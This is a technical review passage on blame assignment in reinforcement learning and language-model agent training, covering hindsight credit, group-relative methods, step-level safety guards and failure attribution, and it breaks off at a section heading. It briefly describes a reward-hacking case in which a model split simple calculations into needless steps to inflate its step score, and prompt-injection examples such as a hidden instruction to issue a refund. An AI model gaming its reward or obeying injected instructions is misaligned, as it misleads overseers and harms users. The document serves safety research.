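$$V(s) = \sum_z z\,P(z\mid s,a)\,\frac{P(z\mid s)}{P(z\mid s,a)} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\,z \;\Big|\; s,a\Big]$$

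The expected cost after action $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,a]$. Subtracting $V(s)$ from it gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\Big)\,z \;\Big|\; s,a\Big]$$

Each action's blame is therefore the cost × (1 − p/h), where p is the action's ordinary probability and h is its probability in hindsight. In the heater example, every episode with a violation contains the same first four actions, so h is 1 for each of them.

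| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given a violation | Weight | Chance of a violation after the action | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: normal heat at 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| a2: high heat at 74 | 1/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| a3: high heat at 83 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| a4: cool at 92 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matches the advantages from an accurate critic. For a2 to a4, it also matches the changes in a perfect predictor's estimate. The averages are the same as with an ordinary baseline, but the values from single episodes are less noisy. For example, a1 gets zero in every episode instead of 0.90 or −0.10.

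The formula requires every outcome that is possible from a state to remain possible after the action, and an action that rules out a violation breaks this condition. Cooling at 83 lowers the chance of a violation from an average of 0.6 to zero, so its advantage should be −0.6. But an episode in which the agent cools there contains no violation, so the formula multiplies the weight by zero and gives cooling no credit. The update still discourages high heat, but at 40 per cent of the correct strength. If the agent chose high heat at 83 in 99 episodes out of 100, the update would have only 1 per cent of the correct strength, so the agent would be slowest to change the unsafe choices it makes most often.

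Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version without this weakness. It takes every episode that passes through the state, whatever the agent did there, and estimates an action's expected cost as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,z \;\Big|\; s\Big]$$

At 83, 60% of episodes end in a violation. The value for high heat is 0.6 × 1/0.6 = 1, and the value for cooling is zero because its hindsight probability is zero. Both values are correct. This version can also update the value of an action that the agent did not take in the episode.

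### Tests of hindsight credit

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested two forms of the method on three small tasks, averaging each result over 100 runs. One form, described above, looks back from the total reward, and the other looks back from the states the agent later reached. All three tasks used rewards, not safety costs.

The task most like a slow violation gave the agent a choice at the start, followed by states that looked the same whatever it had chosen. Only the last state showed whether the choice had been good. A critic that predicted from the identical states learned poorly. Using complete episodes solved this, but learning got worse when the researchers added random rewards along the way. The form that looked back from later states handled this noise best. The form that looked back from the total reward did no better than the ordinary method, because the noise had changed the total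 too.

In the second task, the agent could take a shortcut to the goal at any step. The hindsight method learned to take it faster than the standard method did, especially when the policy rarely tried it. The third task had no delay, only two actions with similar, noisy rewards. Both forms of the hindsight method again learned faster than the standard one.

The hindsight probabilities are harder to learn in larger tasks because they change whenever the policy does. In his master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) found that the learned estimates did not keep up well with these changes. When he supplied the exact probabilities, the method clearly outperformed the ordinary one on all his tasks, so the weak point seems to be the estimates rather than the idea. These tasks also used rewards.

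The ratio of the two probabilities also causes trouble, because a small error in a low probability can change the ratio enormously. *Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) replaces direct division with an estimation technique from research on evaluating policies from recorded data. The method was tested on grid worlds, a lunar lander and simulated walking and swimming, with the whole reward delayed until the end. It learned faster and finished with higher rewards than a standard algorithm on most tasks, and did about equally well on two. Its lead tended to be larger in longer episodes. Each result comes from three training runs.

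Better blame assignment probably does not explain these gains. Velu and colleagues examined one position in a grid world where moving left led into fire and moving right led to a diamond. When the episode's total reward was −100, their method gave both moves the same ratio, 0.139. When the total was 69, the ratios were 0.015 and 0.014. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the outcome and hardly on the action. It also stayed between 0 and 1, so a good move in a bad episode always got some blame. Direct division gave a ratio of 4.019 for moving right in the bad episode, which would have turned that blame into credit. The stabilised method made training steadier but lost much of this distinction between good and bad moves.

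Velu and colleagues expect their method to work poorly when the total can only be zero or one, because the agent sees too little variety in outcomes. A penalty of 1 for a violation is such a case.

### Separating luck from skill

Hindsight can also improve the baseline. Suppose that in one episode out of five, the heater has a hidden fault that causes a violation whatever the agent does after 74 degrees. The average cost from 74 is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. When a fault occurs, subtracting this ordinary baseline from the cost of 1 gives a blame of 0.72 for whatever the agent did at 74, even if it chose correctly.

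After the episode, a maintenance log may show the fault. If the baseline uses the log, it equals the expected cost for that kind of episode, 1 if there was a fault and 0.1 if not. Blame in a faulty episode is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the variance of the blame at 74 falls from 0.20 to 0.07. The principle behind counterfactual credit assignment, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, is that the baseline may use anything learned later about luck but nothing that reveals the agent's action.

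To see why the exclusion is necessary, suppose the baseline's inputs include whether the machine reached 92 degrees. Without faults, a violation occurs if and only if the machine reaches 92, so the baseline predicts every outcome perfectly and every action gets a blame of zero. The agent learns nothing because the baseline counts the effect of the agent's choice as luck.

In the policy update, the blame multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. Let $\Phi$ be the hindsight information and $V(s,\Phi)$ the baseline that uses it. If $\Phi$ is independent of the action in state $s$, the baseline's average effect on the update is

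$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s,\Phi)\big]\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s,\Phi)\big]\;\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 under any policy. The baseline removes noise without changing the average update. If $\Phi$ contains information about the action, the two parts no longer separate and the update is generally biased. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, when independence holds, the variance of the advantage estimate is never higher than with an ordinary baseline.

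A designer can choose $\Phi$ by hand, for example by including the weather or another driver's hidden intentions. Mesnard and colleagues instead train a network to extract it from the whole trajectory. A second network predicts the agent's action from $\Phi$, and training penalizes the first network when $\Phi$ makes the action easier to predict.

They tested the method on a grid world in which the agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second and use the key to open a door in the third. Opening the door earned 1, and the key earned nothing by itself. In the harder version, every apple in an episode was worth either 1 or 10, at random. An agent that collects all the apples but has not yet learned to use the key earns 10 or 100, so an ordinary baseline is 55. When apples are worth 10, the estimated advantage is 46 if the agent happens to take the key and open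 the door, and 45 if it doesn't. When they are worth 1, the estimates are −44 and −45. With a baseline that accounts for the apples' value, the estimates are 1 with the key and door and 0 without, whatever the apples are worth.

An ordinary algorithm needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80 per cent of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment reached that rate much sooner, and it also beat both forms of hindsight credit assignment. When all apples were worth 1, counterfactual credit assignment and the ordinary algorithm both solved the task perfectly.

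In another test, each episode mixed several unrelated tasks, some with large rewards and some with small ones. The new method solved all of them within 500 million steps, while the ordinary algorithm still failed at those with small rewards after two billion. In a simpler test, the method did worse than usual when the outcome depended very little on luck, because some information about the action leaked into the baseline. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance much worse.

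These experiments all used rewards, and the benefit may be smaller for safety costs. Most of the luck came from rewards unrelated to the action in question, such as the apples. A CMDP already keeps the cost of a violation separate from task rewards, so the apples would not affect the cost critic. The remaining luck would be in the violation itself, such as a hidden fault or another driver's mistake.

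### What a counterfactual requires

Counterfactuals are easy to work out for the heater because its response to each setting is certain. In a system with chance events, they require a structural causal model, which describes each event as a fixed function of earlier events and random noise. The analyst infers the noise from the actual run, changes the action in the model, and computes the new result with the same noise.

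A simulator that can return to an earlier state and replay the same random events can directly test what would have happened after a different action. If it returns to the same state but draws new random events, it estimates an average effect, like the advantage. Some methods for training language-model agents replay runs this way. Estimating averages can take many runs. Comparing two actions at each of 1,000 steps in one trajectory, with 100 runs per action, takes 200,000 runs.

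Recorded data alone may not be enough to determine which action would have had to be different. Mesnard and colleagues give a medical example in which two thirds of treated patients recover, compared with one third of untreated ones. One possible explanation is that a third of patients always recover, a third never do, and a third recover only with the drug. Another is that two thirds recover only with the drug, and the remaining third recover only without it. Both explanations fit the recovery rates.

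The two explanations disagree about a treated patient who did not recover. Under the first, the patient would not have recovered without the drug either, so the drug is not to blame, while under the second, the patient would have recovered without it, so the drug is entirely to blame. A larger trial would not show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

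Mesnard and colleagues argue that this does not matter for learning the best policy on average. The drug raises the recovery rate by a third under both explanations, so an agent that learned from either would choose it. The wrong explanation can slow learning, because the variance of the individual estimates is 1/6 under the first and 1 under the second. Their method avoids choosing between the explanations by estimating what would have happened on average, given only the hindsight information $\Phi$. They prove that data are enough to determine this average if $\Phi$ is independent of the action and the causal model meets a further technical condition.

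An investigator who wants to know which action caused a specific violation needs more than that average. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume a type of causal model that rules out one kind of implausible counterfactual, but data cannot confirm the assumption.

Even with a known model, finding every cause exactly takes too much computation in long runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic developed a tree search that approximates agents' degrees of responsibility within a fixed budget. In three card games, it almost always came closer to the ideal answer than random or exhaustive search did. But sometimes the recorded run did not contain enough information about the random events behind it for a good approximation, even with unlimited computation.

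## How is blame placed when language-model agents are trained?

At each step, a language-model agent reads the record of its task so far and writes a text command, such as a web search or an instruction to send a file. A program runs the command and adds the result to the record. One attempt can take dozens of steps and thousands of tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one at a time.

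An accurate critic could divide the blame in the heater example, but developers often train language models without a critic. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a critic of similar size to the agent takes a lot of memory and makes training less stable. Its estimates also tend to be biased when the only reward comes at the end of a long task.

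### One score for the whole attempt

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. The agent tries the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a single score $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training applies this one number to every token of the attempt.

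*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a violation that builds up over several steps. An agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. In one attempt it shares the file this way, then notices the mistake and deletes the link. That attempt scores −1 and the other three score 0.

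The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the violating attempt has an advantage of −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73, and each of the others has about +0.58. In the violating attempt, deleting the link gets −1.73, the same as creating it. In the safe attempts, every step gets +0.58, even if the agent had already moved the file and ran out of time to share it.

Dividing by the standard deviation means a score of −100 for the violation would produce the same advantages. If three of the four attempts broke the rule, each of those three would get only −0.58. If all four did, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from them. Rare violations cause a similar problem, because when one attempt in a hundred breaks the rule, 96 per cent of groups of four contain no violation.

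Some of the misplaced blame cancels out. If all four attempts begin by listing the files, that step gets −1.73 once and +0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. Once the link exists, every later step gets blamed whatever the agent does, so over many groups the blame doesn't favour any one step over another. But if the agent rarely tries to repair its mistakes, the misplaced blame has few chances to average out, and each update makes the repair less likely.

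### Comparing attempts at the same point

GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, identifies situations that occur in more than one attempt. For each situation, it compares what followed each time to calculate a local advantage, then adds this to the advantage for the whole attempt.

The overheating machine shows what this changes. Suppose the agent makes four attempts, each starting with normal heat at 70 degrees. The first is the bad run. The second chooses high heat at 74 and cools at 83, and the other two choose normal heat at 74 and stay safe. Without discounting, the local advantages are:

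| Temperature | Actions compared | Local advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Normal heat in all four attempts | −1.73 in the bad run, +0.58 in the others |
| 74 | High heat in two, normal heat in two | −1.73 in the bad run, +0.58 in the others |
| 83 | High heat in one, cooling in one | −1 for high heat, +1 for cooling |
| 92 | Cooling in one | 0 |

The comparison at 83 is correct. At 92 there is nothing to compare, so cooling gets no extra blame, although it still gets the −1.73 assigned to the whole attempt. At 70 and 74, the same action gets opposite advantages in different attempts because of what the agent did later.

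In *ADASTEP*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real training runs. In one task, an agent had to buy a pack of meat snacks in a particular flavour. Two attempts chose the right flavour on the same page and succeeded, one in 8 steps and the other in 23, after some pointless browsing. GiGPO gave the correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In another task, the agent had to cool a pot, and four attempts washed it, which doesn't help. GiGPO gave the washing an advantage of 4.13 in the one attempt that happened to succeed afterwards.

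AdaStep, their method, multiplies each local advantage by a weight that depends on how much the choice of action mattered in that situation:

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{variance of the average outcome between actions}}{\text{total variance of the outcome}}$$

At 70 degrees the heater's agent always picks normal heat, so its choice accounts for none of the variance in outcomes and the ideal weight is 0. At 83 degrees the choice fully determines the outcome, so the weight is 1. At 74 degrees the average outcome is −0.6 after high heat and 0 after normal heat. The agent chooses high heat one time in six, so the variance between actions is 1/6 × 5/6 × 0.36 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which makes the weight 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. In the snack example, AdaStep's advantages for the correct click were 1.07 and 0.35.

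The weight has to be estimated from the attempts. AdaStep does this only when a situation has at least two different actions with two outcomes each, and otherwise uses a weight of 1. In the heater's group, this default leaves the misleading comparison at 70 unchanged. The choice of default greatly affects results. With a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, success was 82.4 per cent with a default of 1 but 77.0 per cent with the average weight as the default, slightly below GiGPO's 77.6.

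### Asking the model to look back

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, applies the hindsight formula from the previous section to language models. The formula compares an action's probability once the outcome is known with its ordinary probability. To estimate the first probability, HCAPO adds the outcome to the agent's own prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action it took, instead of training a separate network.

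The ordinary probability is harder to get for free text, so HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability over the steps of the attempt. This can erase differences in blame between steps. In the heater's bad run, every action has a hindsight probability of 1, so dividing by the average gives 1 for each action and the blame is equal again. Dividing by the ordinary probabilities would give 6 for high heat at 74, about 1.7 for high heat at 83, and 1 for the rest.

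HCAPO then multiplies this ratio by the attempt's final reward. If a failed attempt scores 0, the ratio has no effect, so the method separates useful steps from useless ones only in successful attempts. To use it on violations, a designer would have to give them a nonzero score.

The table shows success rates in per cent for the same 7-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from the paper that introduced GiGPO. Wang and colleagues report different figures for GiGPO, so the methods are best compared within a single study.

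| Study | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| | GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| | HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | GRPO | 80.5 | 66.1 |
| | GiGPO | 92.7 | 77.6 |
| | AdaStep | 97.7 | 82.4 |

All three step-level methods clearly beat GRPO. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between HCAPO's own training runs. HCAPO's agent did need fewer steps per WebShop task, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 under GRPO, and its hindsight calculation took only 8.3 per cent of the training time. Wang and colleagues also tested AdaStep with two smaller models and on simulated science experiments, and it beat GiGPO in every combination, by 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points.

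Both studies measured task success, not safety. The difference matters because the methods rely on frequent comparisons between attempts that reach the same situation. An agent in a small simulated shop visits the same pages many times, but a violation that takes many steps to develop may pass through situations that no other attempt reaches. Wang and colleagues say that handling environments where no situations match exactly is an open problem.

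### Labelling the first hazardous step

Several safety studies from 2026 assign blame to single steps, but they train a guard instead of the agent. A guard is a separate model that reads each command before the program runs it and can block it.

A few methods train the agent itself. RUBAS (2026), mentioned in *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), scores an agent's complete trajectories against a list of safety criteria. *RLVP*, the method with the inaction trap, penalises individual bad steps during training.

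A guard needs examples of the step at which it should have intervened, but most collections of agent trajectories only have labels for whether the whole run was unsafe. Lin and colleagues therefore labelled the first hazardous step in three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.1 proposed each label, and two people reviewed it independently and settled any disagreement. The labelled step must cause a concrete hazard, not merely look sensitive, and must be the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary by itself. If the record doesn't show clearly where that happened, the trajectory keeps its overall label but is left out of measurements of timing.

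In the file example, the label goes on the step that creates the public link, not on the steps that find and move the file. The heater example is less clear, because Lin and colleagues define the hazard as a dangerous "outcome or transition". An annotator could pick a4, which completes the violation, or a3, which makes it certain.

The reviewers chose the same step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and came within one step of each other in 90 to 95 per cent. People can evidently apply the rules fairly consistently, although most of these benchmarks contain immediate hazards, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Reviewers would probably disagree more about violations with several joint causes.

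DreamGuard also learns from the steps just before the hazard. It trains one predictor on the hazard itself and another on the risk building up in the trajectory so far. The second predictor's target is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, then 0.51 and 0.26 at the two steps before that. These targets depend only on distance from the hazardous step. If a4 is the heater's hazardous step, normal heat at 70 gets a target of 0.26, although it contributed nothing.

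This is less harmful in a guard than in a penalty for the agent, because the targets describe how risky the situation is and don't directly discourage any action. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually developing violations, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe trajectories, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised a false alarm in 3.7 per cent of safe ones. But these rates are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories, and the guard had trained on other trajectories from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which it had not trained on, it intervened before the hazard in 34.8 per cent.

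Lin and colleagues then attached DreamGuard to a working agent in 100 test cases. Without a guard, the agent stayed safe in 19 per cent of the dangerous cases and completed 94 per cent of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 73 per cent of the dangerous cases and completed 90 per cent of the harmless ones.

### Trajectories that differ at one step

A guard trained on ordinary examples may learn that certain tools or topics are dangerous, regardless of what the agent does with them. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with matched examples. Its data generator writes an unsafe trajectory around one chosen risky step, then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. A fourth trajectory uses the same tools for a harmless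 purpose.

Since the first three trajectories share their whole history, only the action at the chosen step can explain why one is unsafe. For the heater, a pair could share the readings 70, 74 and 83 and then differ in whether the agent cools or heats. The pair would isolate a3, but it would also train the guard to treat high heat at 74 as safe, since that action appears in both trajectories.

The generator keeps only plans with exactly one unsafe step. This makes the labels clear, but it excludes the violations that make attribution difficult, in which two or more steps share the blame.

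Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on these examples, first by imitation and then with a version of GRPO. The second stage gives more weight to either safe or unsafe actions, whichever the guard currently judges less accurately. Labels on intermediate steps raised its average accuracy on complete trajectories from 80.4 to 83.8 per cent.

In tests with an agent on two benchmarks of attacks through hidden instructions, the guard reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77 per cent relative to an unguarded agent, and the agent completed 2.8 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentHarm, in which users themselves ask for harmful things, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell by much more than on the other benchmarks, from 71 to 53 per cent.

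### Rewarding timely intervention

Gu and colleagues trained a guard called StepSafe to decide when to intervene as well as whether to. They marked three steps in each unsafe trajectory, with labels from another language model: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. The guard can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it, and its score depends on the stage:

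| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks the policy | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Later, with time still left | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the policy-breaking step is also the last chance, the final row applies.

Gu and colleagues assume that the last chance to prevent harm never comes before the policy is broken. This is reasonable for an agent that copies private data into a report and later emails it, because blocking the email prevents the harm. The assumption fails for the heater, where the last chance is a3 but the policy is broken at a4, so a guard that waited for a4 would act too late.

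During training, the guard gives several responses at the same step of a recorded trajectory. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose a risk has become visible and the guard gives four responses. One continues (scoring −1), two ask (1 each) and one stops (0.5). Their advantages are about −1.83 for continuing, 0.83 for each ask and 0.17 for stopping. The guard's later actions don't affect these advantages.

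To test this, Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with four ways of assigning credit. The combined score in the table is the percentage of unsafe trajectories detected plus the percentage of safe ones not flagged, minus 100.

| Method | Harms not stopped in time | Safe trajectories left alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on whole runs | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| GRPO on step scores | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
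| GiGPO | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| Comparison at the same step | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Comparison at the same step let the fewest harms through, but it also interrupted the most safe work. Part of its advantage therefore comes from intervening more often in general, and its combined score is only 1.6 points higher than that of GRPO on whole runs. The second row shows that finer scores can make results worse. In that version, the many routine steps dominated the update.

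The complete StepSafe guard reached a combined score of 53.0, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard. Most of its gain over the untrained model came from imitating labelled answers, which raised the score from 28.5 to 46.2. Step-level credit added 5.7 points. Feedback on the model's reasoning, including rules the model wrote after its own false alarms, added the final 1.1 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general model without this training, scored 66.6.

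Researchers disagree about when a guard should intervene. Lin and colleagues treat every step of advance warning as an advantage of DreamGuard. Gu and colleagues treat an intervention two or more steps before the last chance to intervene as a fault, because it stops harmless work or reacts to something unrelated. In their test on 1,260 unsafe trajectories, the larger of two StepSafe guards first intervened at the last chance in 29.3 per cent and missed 10.9 per cent.

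A guard is also easier to train than an agent. The guard's trajectory is already recorded, so several responses can be based on the same history, and every step is labelled with the right answer. An agent's actions change what happens next, and nobody has labelled the states it reaches. The success of these guards is evidence that a model can learn to recognise a hazardous step, but it doesn't show that step-level penalties would make an agent safer.

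### Finding the decisive step

If a program could find the step that caused a failure, a developer could penalise that step alone. The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests how well programs can do this on 184 records of failed tasks by teams of language-model agents. They must find the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In the heater example, the decisive step is a2, because normal heat at 70 was not a mistake.

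*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. One agent retrieves two film rankings. A second agent compares them at step 16 and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, so step 19 reports five shared films instead of six. The decisive step is 16, although the error becomes visible at step 19.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists early results, which were poor. On 126 records from automatically designed teams of agents, three methods that simply ask a language model found the exact step at fault in 16 to 18 per cent of cases, while a random guess found it in 19 per cent. On 58 longer records from a hand-designed team, the same methods found it in 5 to 7 per cent.

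Newer methods follow how information moves between steps. Liao and colleagues work backwards from the visible failure to the earlier outputs it used. They mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and separately look for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether fixing each one would have let the task succeed. The method found the exact step at fault in 50 per cent of the automatic records and 33 per cent of the hand-designed ones, or about 45 per cent overall.

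Deng and colleagues also map which steps depend on which. With the best of three underlying models, their method found the exact step in 52.7 per cent of all 184 records, while the same model asked directly found it in 17.9 per cent. The gap narrows to 71.7 against 68.5 per cent if an answer within three steps counts as correct. Language models can therefore often find the right part of a failed run without help, and the newer methods mainly improve the final choice among neighbouring steps. That choice is important for training because the step next to a mistake may be the attempt to fix it.

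Accuracy is higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose designers insert known errors into the runs. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3 per cent on 300 of its text records, but direct questioning already reached 69.7 per cent. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than an agent's own. Experts labelled the original benchmark by discussing each case, and nobody replayed the runs with a correction, so an accuracy of 53 per cent there measures agreement with those experts.

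Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs. The agent was 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate on later tasks than when the system relied on its own analysis. The advice changed the agent's instructions rather than its training, and the failures diagnosed were wrong answers, not safety violations.

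Another approach takes a score for each step from training that has already happened. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the trained agent with the reference model that its training penalised it for straying from. They prove that, if training reached its optimum, the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

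where $\pi^*$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An action that training made less likely has a negative advantage. This needs no labels or replays, and Oh and colleagues use it to locate errors in failed runs, among other things. But the score reflects only what the training rewarded. If the training never penalised a kind of harm, the formula can't be expected to blame the steps that lead to it.

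### Replaying the run

A more direct test is to go back to a step and have the agent decide again. Shah (2026) built a tool for this, described in *Causal Agent Replay*. The tool keeps the record up to the chosen step, has the same model make a new decision, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions, it compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome.

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the loss, but the agent has already decided by then, so replaying from the call would nearly always produce another refund. Replaying from the decision might lead to a different outcome.

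The complication is that everything after the chosen step also runs afresh. The agent may avoid the failure because it makes a better decision much later, and the chosen step then gets credit for the difference. The heater's known probabilities show how large this effect can be:

| Action replayed | Chance of a violation in the new runs | Reduction from the actual run | Reduction minus that of the next action |
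|---|---|---|---|
| a1: normal heat at 70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a2: high heat at 74 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| a3: high heat at 83 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| a4: cool at 92 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a5: cool at 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying a1 helps as much as replaying a2, although the agent chooses normal heat at 70 every time. All of the improvement comes from later choices. These figures equal the cost-to-go minus the baseline under terminal attribution.

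Shah chooses the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. In the heater example this is a3, whereas the decisive step as defined in Who&When would be a2. A developer who used one method to check the other would mistake this difference in definition for an error.

Another solution, shown in the last column, is to subtract the next action's reduction. This removes the effect of the later choices and leaves the blame that an accurate critic would assign. However, each figure is noisier because it now contains the random error of two estimates.

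Shah's rule depends on how the agent usually behaves. Suppose the agent cools at 83 only once in a hundred times. Twenty replays from a3 would then have an 82 per cent chance of producing no safe run, in which case the tool would move the point of commitment back to a2. Other methods avoid this problem by replacing the action with a corrected one, but somebody has to supply the correction.

The tool also estimates Shapley values for failures that require several mistakes. Shah tested it on an artificial case in which two steps both had to go wrong and a third was irrelevant. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and approximately 0 to the third. The total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91. By contrast, replaying single steps counted part of the blame twice.

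These tests used small artificial systems in which the cause of failure was known, and Shah reports no accuracy on real failures. Replay also requires simulated tools, because running the real ones again could repeat an action, such as issuing a refund. Replays with simulated tools can still differ from the original run, because models hosted by a company can give different answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting. The tool therefore reports how often a replayed step matched the original.

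## How can one tell whether blame was placed well?

Researchers judge a method of assigning blame in three ways. They compare the blame it assigns with known per-step costs or with the steps that people marked as wrong, change the blamed step to see whether the violation still happens, or train an agent on the assigned blame and count how often it breaks the rule.

The overheating machine shows how much these can disagree. Suppose the designer allows no violations, and the agent learns about each action only from the cost assigned to it, with no critic to pass later costs back to earlier actions. The table compares three places to assign the bad run's cost of 1.

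| Action charged | Matches the rule's own cost? | Would a different action there have prevented the violation? | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| a4: cool at 92 | Yes | No | To stop cooling at 92. It still breaks the rule in 10 per cent of episodes, and the machine gets hotter afterwards |
| a3: high heat at 83 | No | Yes | To cool at 83. It never breaks the rule |
| a2: high heat at 74 | No | Yes | To avoid high heat at 74. It never breaks the rule, but gives up heat that the rule allows |

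Blaming a4 matches the rule's cost function perfectly but fails both other tests. Yet the same cost function would train a safe agent if an accurate critic propagated the blame back to a2 and a3. A trained agent's behaviour therefore tests the cost function and the learning algorithm together.

Agreement also depends on who wrote the labels, since an annotator could mark either a2 or a3. Blaming a4 fails all three tests with either label.

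### Accurate blame does not guarantee a better agent

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both how accurately blame was placed and how well the resulting agents performed. Its method, FAULT, has a language-model agent list the errors in its own finished attempts and quote the step where each occurred. A program checks the quotations. The method then estimates from past outcomes how much each type of error harms the result, and divides a limited penalty among the faulty steps.

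A separate language model marked the decisive error in each failed attempt at ALFWorld's household tasks, to provide a reference for measuring accuracy. The steps in each attempt were ranked by penalty, largest first, and the score was the average of 1 divided by the marked step's rank, so a perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

When both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT's agent beat GiGPO's by 10.4 percentage points on ALFWorld. On questions that required a search engine, FAULT's agent scored 43.8 per cent, below GiGPO's at 46.5 and that of GRPO, which assigns equal blame to every step of an attempt, at 45.7. FAULT's accuracy at locating errors was measured on ALFWorld, so it may be lower in search tasks. Those tasks are also shorter, so there is less to gain from finding the right step.

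The same labels can also produce different agents, depending on how training uses them. *ScalePRM* (2025) used one model's judgements of the steps in mathematical solutions to train a language model in several ways. The best version solved 44.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 41.1 per cent for a version that used only the final verdict on each solution. The worst version added the average step score to the reward, and the model learned to raise that score by splitting simple calculations into needless steps.

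*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. The paper proves that even when a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the language model can learn arbitrarily slowly, because the speed of learning depends on how much the scores vary among the answers the language model currently tends to give. A reward model that works well for one language model may therefore work poorly for another.

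The heater shows a similar effect. Suppose that at 83 degrees the correct costs are 1 for high heat and 0 for cooling. If the agent chooses high heat 60 per cent of the time, the variance of the cost is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it chooses high heat 99 per cent of the time, the variance is only 0.0099, and the agent takes much longer to learn to cool, even though the costs are the same. Comparing the costs with labels would not reveal this, because the comparison ignores how often the agent chooses each action.

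### Testing blame by changing the step

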